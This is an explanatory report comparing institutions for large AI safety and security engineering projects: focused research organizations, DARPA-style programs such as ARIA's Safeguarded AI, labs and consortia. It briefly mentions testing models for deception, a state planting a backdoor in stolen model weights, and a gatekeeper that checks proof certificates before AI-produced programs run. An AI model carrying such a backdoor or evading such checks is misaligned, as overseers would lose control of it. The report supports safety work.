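# Which Institutional Forms Suit Large Alignment and Security Engineering Projects

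## What these projects need from an institution

Most research on AI safety and computer security produces findings, but some of it has to produce a working system, such as an encryption library with its dangerous code replaced, a tool that checks software for errors, a data center that a foreign intelligence service cannot break into, or a common set of tests for AI models. These systems are safety infrastructure, meaning shared software, hardware, data or tooling that others rely on to make AI or computer systems safer. Each one needs an institution to employ a team of engineers for the years it takes to build.

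*The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025) proposes that the US government spend $100 million to translate widely used code into a safer programming language. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated all funding for technical work on AI safety at roughly the same amount a year in 2025. A funder with that much money and a well-defined safety system to build could found a nonprofit for the one project, hire a manager to contract the work out, pay a government laboratory, persuade several companies to pool their staff, or give the money to a team inside an AI company. Often the idea for a project exists before anyone has decided who should employ the engineers. Since January 2026, IFP has offered authors introductions to philanthropic funders and help finding a project lead through *The Launch Sequence*, its collection of proposals for such projects.

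### What makes a project engineering-heavy

A project is engineering-heavy when it combines five features: it has to produce one integrated product, it needs tens of full-time staff, it needs them for years, little of the work would make a publishable paper, and most users are outside the team that builds it. The combination matters more than the size. A hard theorem can take years and a big experiment can take a big staff, but neither needs a release schedule or someone to answer bug reports from outside users. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, who start nonprofits for this kind of work, look for projects that 10 to 30 people can finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million (*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, 2025), so a $100 million project is large by their standard.

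One example is the rewriting of open-source libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other programs include and that anyone is free to use and change. Some of the most widely used libraries have almost no staff. Bradley and Sastry cite Dnsmasq, which handles network addresses in most versions of Linux and in many home routers. It had one primary maintainer in 2017, when flaws came to light that let attackers run their own code on affected devices.

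Those flaws came from the way programs use memory. A running program keeps its data in a long row of numbered slots. In the older languages C and C++, the programmer has to keep track of which slots hold what, and a mistake can let the program read or write past the end of its data. Reading too far can give an attacker whatever lies next in memory, perhaps a password, and writing too far can let the attacker take over the machine. Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, was a case of reading too far, and Bradley and Sastry cite a cleanup cost of at least $500 million. They also cite an estimate that about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code are memory errors. A memory-safe language rules out this class of bug. Rust is memory-safe because its compiler, the program that turns written code into something a computer can run, rejects code that breaks strict rules about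 memory. Hurley (2024) describes an exception that lets programmers put risky operations in blocks labeled "unsafe", which reviewers can search for. Hurley also reports that international agencies found memory-unsafe code in 52% of 172 critical open-source projects. Memory safety doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as sending a payment to the wrong account.

Formal verification aims at those other mistakes too. Engineers usually check a program by testing it on examples, but *A New Culture of Mathematical Proof* (Mines Paris – PSL, 2026) points out that testing never guarantees that no bugs remain. In formal verification, engineers first write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. The specification for a program that sorts a list might be that the output holds the same items as the input, in ascending order. They then write a proof that the program meets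 the specification on every possible input, and a computer checks each step. The weak point is the specification. If this one left out "the same items", a program that always returns an empty list would pass. A recent proof about the compression library zlib shows how exact such statements are. It establishes that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data at every compression level. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) gives the condition that the data must be smaller than one gibibyte, about a billion bytes.

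Proofs have also taken a lot of work. Nora Ammann, who directs a research program at the UK funding agency ARIA, writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, verifying the 100 million lines that Bradley and Sastry want to translate into Rust would take about 290,000 person-years. AI is now quickly reducing the work required (a general-purpose model did the zlib work), but people still have to decide what to prove, and the models still need proof tools.

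Building those tools is another engineering-heavy project. The best-known toolkit is Lean, a programming language in which people write proofs for a computer to check. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, and for several years the only other person adding code was a graduate student, Sebastian Ullrich. In 2023 the two founded a nonprofit, the Lean FRO. "Before the FRO, it was a research project," de Moura told the Simons Foundation for *From Trust to Verification* (2026), but people began to expect a better product as the community grew. The nonprofit now has 20 engineers, according to de Moura's slides for another 2026 talk titled *Lean*.

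Protecting model weights is a much bigger job. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies the file has the model. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo (2025) describes the coordinated changes to hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings that it would take to stop the most capable states from stealing them. All of these are needed because an attacker needs only one way in. Nevo judged the United States to be years away from this and put the cost of full-scale secure data centers at tens of billions of dollars. A funder with $100 million could pay for part of it at most, such as hardened software or a better design for tamper-resistant chips.

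Shared evaluation software is smaller and already exists. Evaluations test what an AI model can do and how it behaves. To run them, researchers need a safe place to execute untrusted code, a way to log and audit calls to the model, and a lot of computing power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released a toolkit for this called Inspect in 2024, and reports that every team attempting serious evaluation otherwise builds the supporting infrastructure from scratch. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, citing features in Inspect that would have taken it months to build.

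### Why universities and start-ups often do not build them

All four products are at least partly public goods, meaning that they benefit people who did not pay for them, so markets supply too little of them. If one bank pays to repair OpenSSL, every other bank's servers become safer too, so each bank has a reason to wait for another to pay. A start-up could charge for a repaired version, but then only its customers would be safe. Marblestone and colleagues make the same complaint about scientific tools, arguing that venture capital has little reason to fund a tool that everyone can use. The companies that do make money tend to sell products built on such tools. For example, the start-up Harmonic relies on Lean for its mathematical AI, while Lean is funded by donations.

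*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety investment by one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because others keep part of the value that its safety work creates. The model concerns harms such as toxic output and misinformation, so it applies to shared security tools only by analogy, but it places the shortage at the base of the supply chain, where infrastructure sits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research has high upfront fixed costs and benefits that spill over to competitors, a combination that usually justifies public grants.

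Weight security is a partial exception, since an AI company has a strong reason to guard its most valuable asset. But Nevo argues that the company bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer, and a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't falls behind them. Under the theory, a large user may also pay for a public good if it depends on it enough. In July 2026 Amazon, which uses Lean to check its own software, made the largest donation in the Lean FRO's history.

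Universities don't need to sell anything, and they often start this kind of work, but they struggle to finish and maintain it because academic careers depend on publications. In *Cycling on the Freeway*, Westner, McCloy and colleagues (2025) looked at five software packages that neuroscientists use to analyze brain recordings. Each package has thousands of users, but they estimated that only one to three people know its code well enough to maintain it. Developers get credit for the paper that announces a package but little for the years of maintenance that follow, and people who join later don't get the citations. Grant review adds to the problem, because the US National Institutes of Health scores proposals to continue existing software on "innovation", alongside proposals for new software. Westner and colleagues maintain several of these packages, so they have an interest in the conclusion,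 and they admit that their counting method is rough. But *From Papers to Progress* (2026) describes the same incentives in software engineering research, where one would expect people to value working code.

Staffing is the other difficulty. Students and postdoctoral researchers write most academic software, and *Recommendations to enhance rigor and reproducibility in biomedical research* (2020) puts their turnover at two to five years, about the length of one engineering-heavy project. A university can hire professional engineers instead, but industry pays them far more. Ben Reinhardt's essay *How can we enable more science fiction to become reality?* describes technology that fits neither setting as "too researchy for a startup and too engineering-heavy for academia".

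### Five forms of institution

A focused research organization (FRO), such as the Lean FRO, is a time-limited nonprofit with a full-time team, built to produce one defined tool, dataset or system as a public good.

A DARPA-style program is named after the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military. One program manager chooses outside teams, called performers, and steers them through fixed-term contracts. DARPA put the computer scientist Dan Wallach in charge of TRACTOR, a program to automate translating C into Rust (DARPA, 2024). *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) describes one of its performers, a group led by Somesh Jha.

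National laboratories are permanent, government-funded research sites with their own staff and large facilities, and contractors often run them. State institutes such as AISI are government bodies that employ technical staff directly. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a new laboratory under the US Department of Commerce.

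In a consortium, several organizations pool money, staff or standards but remain independent. The SL5 Task Force is close to a consortium, though it is a project inside a nonprofit. Its more than 50 participants include decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and security officials, and they are drawing up a technical plan for protecting frontier AI (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

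An AI company team, finally, is a safety or security group that a developer of frontier models employs.

| Form | Who sets direction | Who employs the engineers | How long money is assured | Who owns the output | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused research organization | Its founders and board, around one goal agreed with funders | The organization itself | Usually three to seven years, if funders commit in full at the start | The organization, which usually releases it openly | A successor: a foundation, a government body or a company |
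| DARPA-style program | One program manager | The performers | The term of the contract, which the manager can cut short | Usually the performers, with rights of use for the government | Whoever adopts it; nobody by default |
| National laboratory or state institute | The sponsoring department and the institute's director | The laboratory's contractor, or the government | Indefinitely in principle, subject to yearly budgets and politics | The government or the contractor; some release it openly | Permanent staff, or a contractor they pay |
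| Consortium | A board of members | Mostly the members; sometimes a small central staff | As long as members keep paying | The members jointly, or everyone under an open license | The members or the central staff |
| AI company team | The company's management | The company | As long as management wants the work | The company | The company, for as long as it uses the product |

These are the usual arrangements, but real institutions mix them. For example, an FRO can work as a performer for DARPA, and a state institute can hand a product to a nonprofit.

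### What the forms disagree about

The table does not show several disputes, of which the one over planning is probably the oldest. DARPA writes specific, quantitative goals into its contracts. Marblestone and colleagues copied this practice in many of their early proposals but found it hard to forecast the right milestones years ahead. They now keep one long-term aim and revise the near-term goals several times a year. Most of their organizations work in the natural sciences, where experiments fail in unforeseen ways, so the lesson may apply less to rewriting code whose behavior is already known. Contracts can be flexible too. ARIA is offering £20 million for AI-assisted verification in eight-week sprints, so that teams can reset their ambitions as the AI improves.

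A funder also has to decide whether to back one team or several. Backing several makes sense when nobody knows which method will work, because they can try rival ones, but a single team can more easily deliver a product whose parts fit together. The Human Genome Project is the best-known test of this choice, though people still disagree about what it showed.

These projects also need an institution that will maintain the product after its builders leave. Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests that runs on Inspect. AISI, the evaluation nonprofit METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation all use it. AISI pays the nonprofit Arcadia Impact to maintain it. In 2025 Arcadia asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff, got enough for 1.2, and turned to donors for $50,000, according to its Manifund appeal, *Inspect Evals*. Two of the donors, Marius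 Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, wrote that a larger funder ought to be paying. A tool that governments use to test frontier models nearly came to a halt for lack of a sum equal to 0.05% of a $100 million project's budget. The collection survived and has since more than doubled in size, to over 200 tests.

Whether the builders need to be inside an AI company depends largely on the project. Outsiders can rewrite an open-source library without a company's permission. They can also design a defense for a company's model weights, but they cannot install it because the weights sit on the company's own machines. If the builders work inside the company, however, management can end the work or keep the result to itself.

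The last dispute is about how quickly institutions can act and how long they last. The Federation of American Scientists warns that ordinary government procedure could leave federal work on AI security permanently behind the technology. Government bodies do not always last: Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) notes that the US AI Safety Institute survived less than two years in its original form. University institutes can close too, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did in 2024. Ammann writes in SoTA Letters that Anthropic's models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had survived 27 years of unusually careful auditing. Attackers can run the same kind of search, so an institution that needs two years to hire its first engineer leaves old code exposed for that time.

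## The case for focused research organizations

Most of what anyone knows about FROs comes from one nonprofit, Convergent Research, which Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded in 2021 to launch them. Four years later, Marblestone and colleagues knew of no other organization dedicated to launching FROs. In *Get involved*, a guide for people with project ideas, Convergent Research's staff advise using a university, a start-up or some other existing institution if that wouldn't badly compromise the project, because FROs take so much work to fund, launch and run. The remaining candidates for an FRO are engineering-heavy projects that would have to change their purpose to please investors.

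### From proposal to shutdown

Convergent's staff start by looking for tools or datasets that would help a whole field but that no existing institution is likely to build. To find them, they talk to scientists, hold workshops and commission white papers. They estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 such gaps. People with an idea send in a proposal of a few pages, which the staff discuss with outside experts.

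The next step depends on donors. Convergent Research does not fund FROs itself, and it helps a team develop its idea only if a funder in its network is interested. More than 30 funders have provided almost $400 million since 2021, and a gift of $10 million can be enough to anchor a new FRO. Convergent avoids spending years on projects that nobody will fund, but a useful piece of security software could fail at this stage only because no donor finds it exciting.

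Once a funder is interested, the founders write a full technical proposal that sets out milestones and explains how researchers would use the product and how the FRO would hand it over. Convergent's staff also consider whether the product could do harm, and have turned down three or four candidates for that reason. An FRO in the middle of Convergent's usual ranges (20 people, five years, $35 million) spends $350,000 per person per year, including equipment and overheads.

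During those years the team works toward several kinds of milestone. Some are targets for the product's eventual impact. Others, which Convergent calls go/no-go points, are checks on whether the project's premise still holds, and the team can abandon the project early if it doesn't. The smallest are quarterly tasks, such as rerunning a set of samples. Convergent acts as what Marblestone and colleagues call "mission control". Its people sit on the FRO's board, deal with the FRO's funders, hold the team to the most important milestones and sometimes help reorganize the FRO's management.

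An FRO has to close, so its founders plan from the start for someone else to take over the product. Marblestone and colleagues label the possible successors by web domain. A ".org" is a permanent foundation, a ".gov" is a publicly funded service and a ".com" is a company. Even if a company takes over, Convergent intends academics and nonprofits to keep free use of the results for research.

A team with five years of money and no prospect of renewal has a strong reason to finish, and its funders don't take on a permanent commitment. But the deadline also leads to the main objection to FROs, which is that the engineers who understand the product leave at about the time outsiders start to depend on it.

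### When directing researchers pays

University scientists mostly choose what to work on, whereas an FRO's director can assign work to its engineers. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) worked out when that power is worth paying for. They compared universities with private companies, but their argument depends on who controls the work, and an FRO resembles a company in that respect.

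In the model, a researcher can follow a practical strategy, which may advance the project, or an alternative, which will not. Neither the researcher nor the employer knows beforehand which one the researcher will prefer, but the chance that it is the practical one is α. Practical work succeeds with probability p, and success is worth V. A university pays a base wage and lets researchers choose, so it can expect work worth αpV. A company insists on practical work and can expect pV.

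People dislike having to follow the strategy they like less, however, and z is the extra pay that would make up for it. The conflict arises with probability 1 − α, so a company has to add (1 − α)z to the base wage. Direction pays when the extra work is worth more than the extra wages:

(1 − α)pV > (1 − α)z, or more simply pV > z.

Suppose an engineer would accept $160,000 a year for a job with complete freedom. The project needs her to check translated code, which she would choose to do half the time. She would want $80,000 to make up for checking code when she would rather do something else. Since that happens half the time, a directed job must pay her $40,000 more, or $200,000. If she sticks to the task, she has a 50% chance of finishing a component worth $1 million to its users, so her work has an expected value of $500,000, or $300,000 after wages. With freedom, she does the needed work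 only half the time, so the expected value is $250,000, or $90,000 after wages. Directing her therefore adds $40,000 in wages and $250,000 in expected value.

The 25% pay gap in this example is realistic. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Stern of biologists with several job offers, in which the gap was roughly 20–30%. At 25%, researchers who are free to choose their work cost a fifth less than directed ones, so they can be better value only if they would spend more than 80% of their time on the needed task anyway. Few people seem likely to choose to check machine-translated code that often. Aghion and colleagues add that the measured gap may understate the value of freedom, because some scientists would not take a directed job at any salary.

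Giving researchers more freedom can be the better choice for early research. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. At the last stage, wages are small next to the prize, so it makes sense to pay more for researchers who will follow direction. At the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will work out, so success is worth about $10 million, and it can be better to hire cheaper researchers who sometimes pursue their own interests instead. In a second version of the model, those pursuits sometimes start a valuable new line of research, which gives a funder another reason to leave early work to universities.

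So far this is an argument for directed work, which DARPA's performers, national laboratories and AI companies can supply too. The case for a nonprofit depends on who benefits. If a company could collect only a tenth of the component's $1 million value, the engineer's work would bring it $50,000 on average and cost it $200,000, so it would not hire her. An FRO can count the whole benefit to users. (Aghion and colleagues deliberately leave such spillovers out, so this step combines their model with the usual theory of public goods.)

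Their model also points to a problem for FROs. They suggest that universities can credibly promise scientists freedom partly because they are nonprofits. Supervision takes effort, and a dean whose pay does not depend on a project's success has little reason to find out what each scientist ought to be doing. The director of an FRO has no share of the profits either, and so may also have little reason to supervise closely. Convergent relies instead on milestones, board seats and the founders' commitment to the project, but whether these work as well as a share of the profits is an open question.

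### The Great Refactor

Bradley and Sastry want an FRO to carry out the Great Refactor, their plan to translate 100 million lines of code into Rust before 2030. The staff would pick widely used libraries that have few maintainers and already come with good tests. AI models would do most of the translating. Engineers would check that each new library behaves like the old one, and other staff would help maintainers and users switch.

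In their detailed budget, Bradley and Sastry allow $98.15 million over five years for 43 staff, including 15 engineers to check translations and five people to work on adoption. That comes to about $456,000 per person per year, somewhat above the middle of Convergent's range. Only $5 million would go to AI services, and $10 million to grants for open-source maintainers. They suggest that the US government provide $50–75 million and that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon cover 30–40% of the total.

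In a footnote, they explain why they preferred a focused research organization (FRO) to another DARPA project, a new team inside government, or a federally funded research and development center (which the government finances but an outside organization runs). They thought an FRO's independence would make it easier to attract talented people, and that it could take private money and change direction as AI improved.

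The point about private money fits Bradley and Sastry's budget, since they want companies to pay for about a third of the work. Flexibility is a weaker reason for an FRO, because a funder can write it into contracts, as ARIA did with its eight-week sprints. The FRO's independence would also be limited, as Bradley and Sastry suggest tying the government's money to milestones and setting up an advisory board with members from the National Security Agency and the Defense Department.

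Whether to direct the work depends on how much research it still needs. Bradley and Sastry expect it to take "surprisingly little fundamental R&D effort", because general AI models keep getting better at programming. If they are right, the project is at the late stage where direction helps most. Others are still funding research on the problem. DARPA has its TRACTOR program, and Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, is funding a three-year PhD at the University of Bristol, with matching money from the British government's research funder. According to It's FOSS's *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*, the aim is a system that can turn hundreds of thousands of lines of C into safe, correct and maintainable Rust. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026), a post about the same project, calls what to do with existing C code the "harder question" now that the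 case for Rust is clear. But one doctoral student costs little, and Canonical may only be hedging, so the PhD is weak evidence against Bradley and Sastry's view.

The proposed staff looks too small for human review. Bradley and Sastry write that review now takes longer than translation, yet 15 engineers would have to cover 100 million lines in five years. That is about 1.3 million lines per engineer per year, or one line every five seconds of the working day. Automated checks would therefore have to do nearly all the reviewing. Bradley and Sastry plan to build a system for this but admit that even extensive tests may not be enough to show that a translation behaves like the original.

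### The $2 billion estimate

Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. They assume that an exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average, that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. The total also depends on how many vulnerabilities they expect to find in 100 million lines of code, which they don't state.

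Assuming one vulnerability per 1,000 lines gives savings close to their answer. That density implies 100,000 vulnerabilities, of which 70,000 are memory errors. Attackers would exploit 350 of these memory errors, which would cost $1.68 billion, and fixing all 70,000 would cost another $210 million, so the total savings are $1.89 billion. The savings are proportional to the assumed density. At one vulnerability per 10,000 lines they are $189 million, still nearly twice the project's cost, and the project breaks even at about one per 19,000 lines.

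The 0.5% is harder to accept. If it refers to vulnerabilities already found and published, it is too high for this calculation, because many of the 100,000 would otherwise stay hidden for decades. But AI is making hidden bugs easier to find, for both attackers and defenders. The $4.8 million may be too low for libraries that run on millions of machines. Preventing one more bug as costly as Heartbleed would save five times the cost of the whole project.

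The calculation also works only if everyone switches to the new libraries. Bradley and Sastry list slow adoption among the project's limitations but do not adjust the estimate for it. If a quarter of users switched and the code had one vulnerability per 10,000 lines, the savings would be about $47 million, less than half the cost.

Another problem is that Bradley and Sastry compare the project with leaving the code alone, when a funder could now spend the same $100 million on AI that finds and patches bugs in the existing C code. Bradley and Sastry prefer translation because patching does not prevent the next memory error, but patching would not require users to adopt a new library. The Great Refactor would probably repay its cost if people used the results, but the $2 billion figure is little more than a guess.

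Nobody seems to have started it. In July 2026, almost a year after publication, the proposal's web page still carried an appeal for people to build it, and there appears to have been no public announcement of funding or a launch.

### Convergent's record

Marblestone and colleagues list nine FROs and describe at least one achievement of each. EvE Bio released the largest public dataset on how approved drugs interact with human receptor proteins. Forest Neurotech made the first functional images of the human brain using an ultrasound chip. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute wants to cut the cost of measuring proteins in single cells by a factor of 100, and so far it can process about 27 times as many samples at once. Dragonfly, which is building a telescope to map dark matter, has a working prototype. The Lean FRO is the only one of the nine whose work has a direct use in software security.

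These are real products, but Marblestone and colleagues define true success as a change across an entire field, like the one cheap DNA sequencing brought to biology. Few of their organizations have existed long enough to meet that standard.

They are fairly open about what went wrong. Besides the rigid milestones they copied from DARPA, they tried start-up measures such as revenue or the next funding round, but these were poor guides to progress on a research tool. Teams that needed more money halfway through found it especially hard to raise, so Convergent now tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start. It would also like to begin some projects with just enough money to test whether a full FRO is practical. Doing both is difficult because a funder who wants to see the test first will not commit the full budget.

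Some founders also struggled to make big decisions quickly, release work before it felt perfect or manage a growing team, which graduate schools rarely teach scientists to do. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires from industry. Recruitment went better than feared, although FROs still have to work hard to compete with large technology companies for some senior staff. This competition could be a bigger problem in AI security than in biology, because AI companies want the same engineers. Bradley and Sastry budget $350,000–$500,000 a year for each AI engineer.

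Nearly all of this evidence is the founders' testimony. They name no FRO that failed or closed early, even though they included go/no-go points to allow weak projects to be stopped. Nine achievements from nine risky projects might mean that Convergent chooses well or that it counts achievements generously. Without a comparison group, a funder cannot tell whether the same teams would have done as well elsewhere. Bradley and Sastry cite the Lean FRO and FutureHouse as successes, but they are advocates too. Amazon's donation to the Lean FRO is better evidence because Amazon uses the product. An outside evaluator could learn more by comparing the outcomes of projects Convergent launched with those of projects it turned down.

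Governments have started to adopt the form. ARIA and Convergent received nearly 100 applications when they invited ideas for new FROs in areas including mathematics for safe AI. They gave five teams a six-month residency, and one team proposed hardware to help govern AI. Britain has also given initial support to Bind Research, an FRO that studies hard-to-target proteins.

### NSF X-Labs

The largest government program of this kind is X-Labs, run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF asked for comments on the plan in December 2025, when it was called Tech Labs. In May 2026 NSF renamed it and announced $1.5 billion for it over the next decade. Caleb Watney of IFP had proposed a scheme also called X-Labs, partly to fund projects that resemble FROs.

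In slides for applicants, NSF (2026) divides the funding into phases. A team first gets up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. If it passes a review, it gets $10–50 million a year for two to three years, and NSF may then renew the award on the same terms. A team that completed every phase could receive about $40 million to $300 million. The $1.5 billion would pay for about 36 teams at the bottom of that range, or about five at the top.

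NSF requires teams to be independent, even if they begin inside a university. Under the original rules, which NSF has since amended, a team had to control its own money, hiring, research direction and intellectual property, and be able to make decisions "in days not weeks". NSF pays only when a team meets a milestone, but it will renegotiate milestones as the technology changes, which should avoid the rigidity that Convergent regretted.

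Some of this was still vague when teams had to apply. In the summer of 2026, R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported that NSF had not yet written the criteria for choosing which teams would advance to full funding. NSF officials had also softened the independence test, saying it was "not a set of bright-line rules".

X-Labs also differ from Convergent's FROs in purpose. NSF wants them to produce "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment", whereas FROs exist to build things that investors would not pay for. A free Rust library or a shared set of AI evaluations could be very useful without becoming a commercial platform. NSF also excludes projects whose main purpose is to build a testbed or a data center, which could rule out some shared facilities for testing AI.

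In December 2026 NSF named the first seven teams it intends to fund, all of them working on scientific instruments. One is Convergent's Theia Labs, which plans to map proteins and sugars inside tissue. Its selection shows NSF's confidence in Convergent's proposal, but the planning phase has just begun and full funding would not start until 2027.

None of the five topics that NSF has announced covers AI safety or security. The five are scientific instruments, quantum components, AI for physical systems, protein and genome engineering, and energy-efficient computing. AI for physical systems comes closest. That topic is mostly about robotics, but *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, the University of Colorado Boulder's summary for its researchers, includes among its examples preparing AI systems for unpredictable conditions and for contact with people.

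In September 2026 NSF asked the public to suggest further topics, so it could still add one on security. Even then, the Great Refactor might not qualify. Its budget of about $20 million a year is within NSF's range, but NSF will not fund incremental improvements, and Bradley and Sastry mainly want to apply existing tools.

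## The case for DARPA-style programs

A DARPA-style program spreads its money over several teams with different methods, and its manager can stop paying any of them. The Great Refactor would commit almost $100 million to one team and one method. DARPA dates from 1958. The US Energy Department copied DARPA's model in 2009 for its Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), and Britain has since done the same with its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

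### How a program runs

The agency hires a program manager, usually a scientist or engineer from outside government, for three to five years. The manager writes a thesis explaining what should become possible, why nobody is already doing it and why it might work now. The manager then divides the problem into technical areas, such as theory, tools and applications, and invites proposals for each.

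The manager also largely chooses the performers. Committees tend to be wary of unusual ideas, although the measured effect is modest. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the panels had met, novel proposals were 7–9% less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same scores. A manager acting alone can also be cautious. From 1990 to 2006, NSF let its program directors award exploratory grants without outside review. An evaluation judged the grants highly successful, yet the directors spent only a small part of the money available for them.

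Once the contracts start, the manager tests each team's work against milestones and can rewrite or end the contract of a team that is doing badly, which frees money for the others. Before the program ends, the manager looks for a company, a military service or another agency to take over the prototype, a step known as transition.

Suppose a manager has $20 million and each method of translating C into Rust has a 30% chance of working. Giving all the money to one team succeeds 30% of the time. If the manager instead starts eight teams on different methods with $1 million each, the chance that at least one method works is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. A year later the manager can drop six teams and give the remaining two $6 million each.

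The calculation assumes that the teams' chances of success are independent. If all eight rely on the same AI model to understand C, they will mostly succeed or fail together. The calculation also assumes that a year is enough to show which methods work. Franzoni and Veugelers think such early evidence is rare in the natural sciences, where much research needs expensive equipment and a lot of effort before it shows anything. Software is a better fit because a team can run the C original and the Rust translation on a million inputs overnight and count the differences in output.

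*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that the key elements of the DARPA model are flexible administration and program directors with the authority to design programs and to select and manage projects. It finds the model best suited to mission-oriented research on technologies at the bottom of their S-curve, in fields where the usual system for developing new technology works badly. An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, and then levels off. At the bottom, nobody knows which approach will take off, so it makes sense to fund several on a small scale. Further up, the main job is to build the approach that won.

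By this standard, proving large programs correct was a good subject for a DARPA-style program in 2024, but maintaining a collection of AI evaluations is a bad one, because people already know how to do it and the only difficulty is paying for it. Anna Goldstein, who worked on the 2019 paper, told the University of Cambridge that ARPA is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and that there was no evidence it would work well as a general science fund.

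### What happened to ARPA-E's companies

People who praise DARPA usually cite the internet and a few other famous successes, but these examples are little help in estimating how often its programs fail. ARPA-E is easier to study because it funds many young companies whose patents and investors outsiders can trace.

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows 25 companies that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 and compares them with the other US clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010, for a total of 1,287. Some of the comparison companies had money from a different Energy Department office, and some had applied to ARPA-E and nearly won. More than half of the winners already had patents, and more than half already had venture capital, so the comparison adjusts for both, as well as for company age and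 line of business.

From 2011 to 2014 the winners filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.2 times). The two groups did not differ detectably in whether they survived until 2019, whether they were sold or listed on a stock exchange, or how much venture capital they raised by 2017. But with a sample of only 25 companies, the study could have missed a large benefit. The interval for venture capital ran from 0.7 to 5.1 times.

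The rejected applicants did much worse than either group. After the adjustments, they raised venture capital at about a tenth of the rate of ordinary clean-technology companies. ARPA-E's directors may be good at spotting weak companies, or companies that apply to ARPA-E may have riskier plans, in which case the award helped the winners catch up. Goldstein and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They also note that ARPA-E celebrates patents, so the winners may have filed more of them because its directors encouraged it.

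In August 2026 the National Academies published a more favorable evaluation, which Congress had requested. In its main comparison, summarized in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), companies with awards gained more patents and more follow-on funding than rejected applicants. Given the 2020 results, this is the comparison most likely to make ARPA-E look good. According to Grist, the committee also found that $4 billion in awards had led to more than $20 billion in further funding, but some of those companies would surely have raised money anyway. ARPA-E paid for the evaluation, and the National Academies disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advises a firm that invests in clean energy, including some technologies ARPA-E has funded, and the other oversees staff who receive ARPA-E money.

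The committee's most useful finding for a funder of public goods is that about 40% of grants had a "crowding in" effect, meaning that other companies tried to copy a technology after a start-up showed it could work. If so, the 2020 study may have understated ARPA-E's value, because its comparison group would have included some of the companies that benefited.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA has given £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a DARPA-style program on AI safety whose first director was David "davidad" Dalrymple. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the program aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees.

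To control an electricity grid, for example, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. An AI system would then produce a control program and a proof certificate, which is evidence that the program meets the specification. Checking a certificate is easy, even when finding one is very hard. A "gatekeeper" would check the certificate and let the program run only if the certificate passed. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that nobody should deploy powerful AI without a gatekeeper.

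The program had three technical areas. "Scaffolding" covered the languages and software for writing models and checking certificates, "ML" covered machine learning, and "applications" covered testing the results on real problems. ARIA (2024) announced the first funding call, worth £3.5 million, for scaffolding. The sum for machine learning was £18 million.

ARIA never spent that £18 million on machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected, so general-purpose AI would probably soon do much of what the specialized team was supposed to develop. Shortly before applications were due to close, Dalrymple told two colleagues that the most likely outcome was to select nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The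 chief executive agreed on a call, and ARIA canceled the competition.

The other colleague was Nora Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the program's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she moves the £18 million to tooling, previously called scaffolding, and writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient instead, starting with more secure software.

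Tooling has four parts:

- **Theory.** Researchers are looking for a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, on which most business databases still rest.
- **Infrastructure.** This is a database for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. An agent could be required to supply a proof with each new entry, and the database would check it before accepting the entry.
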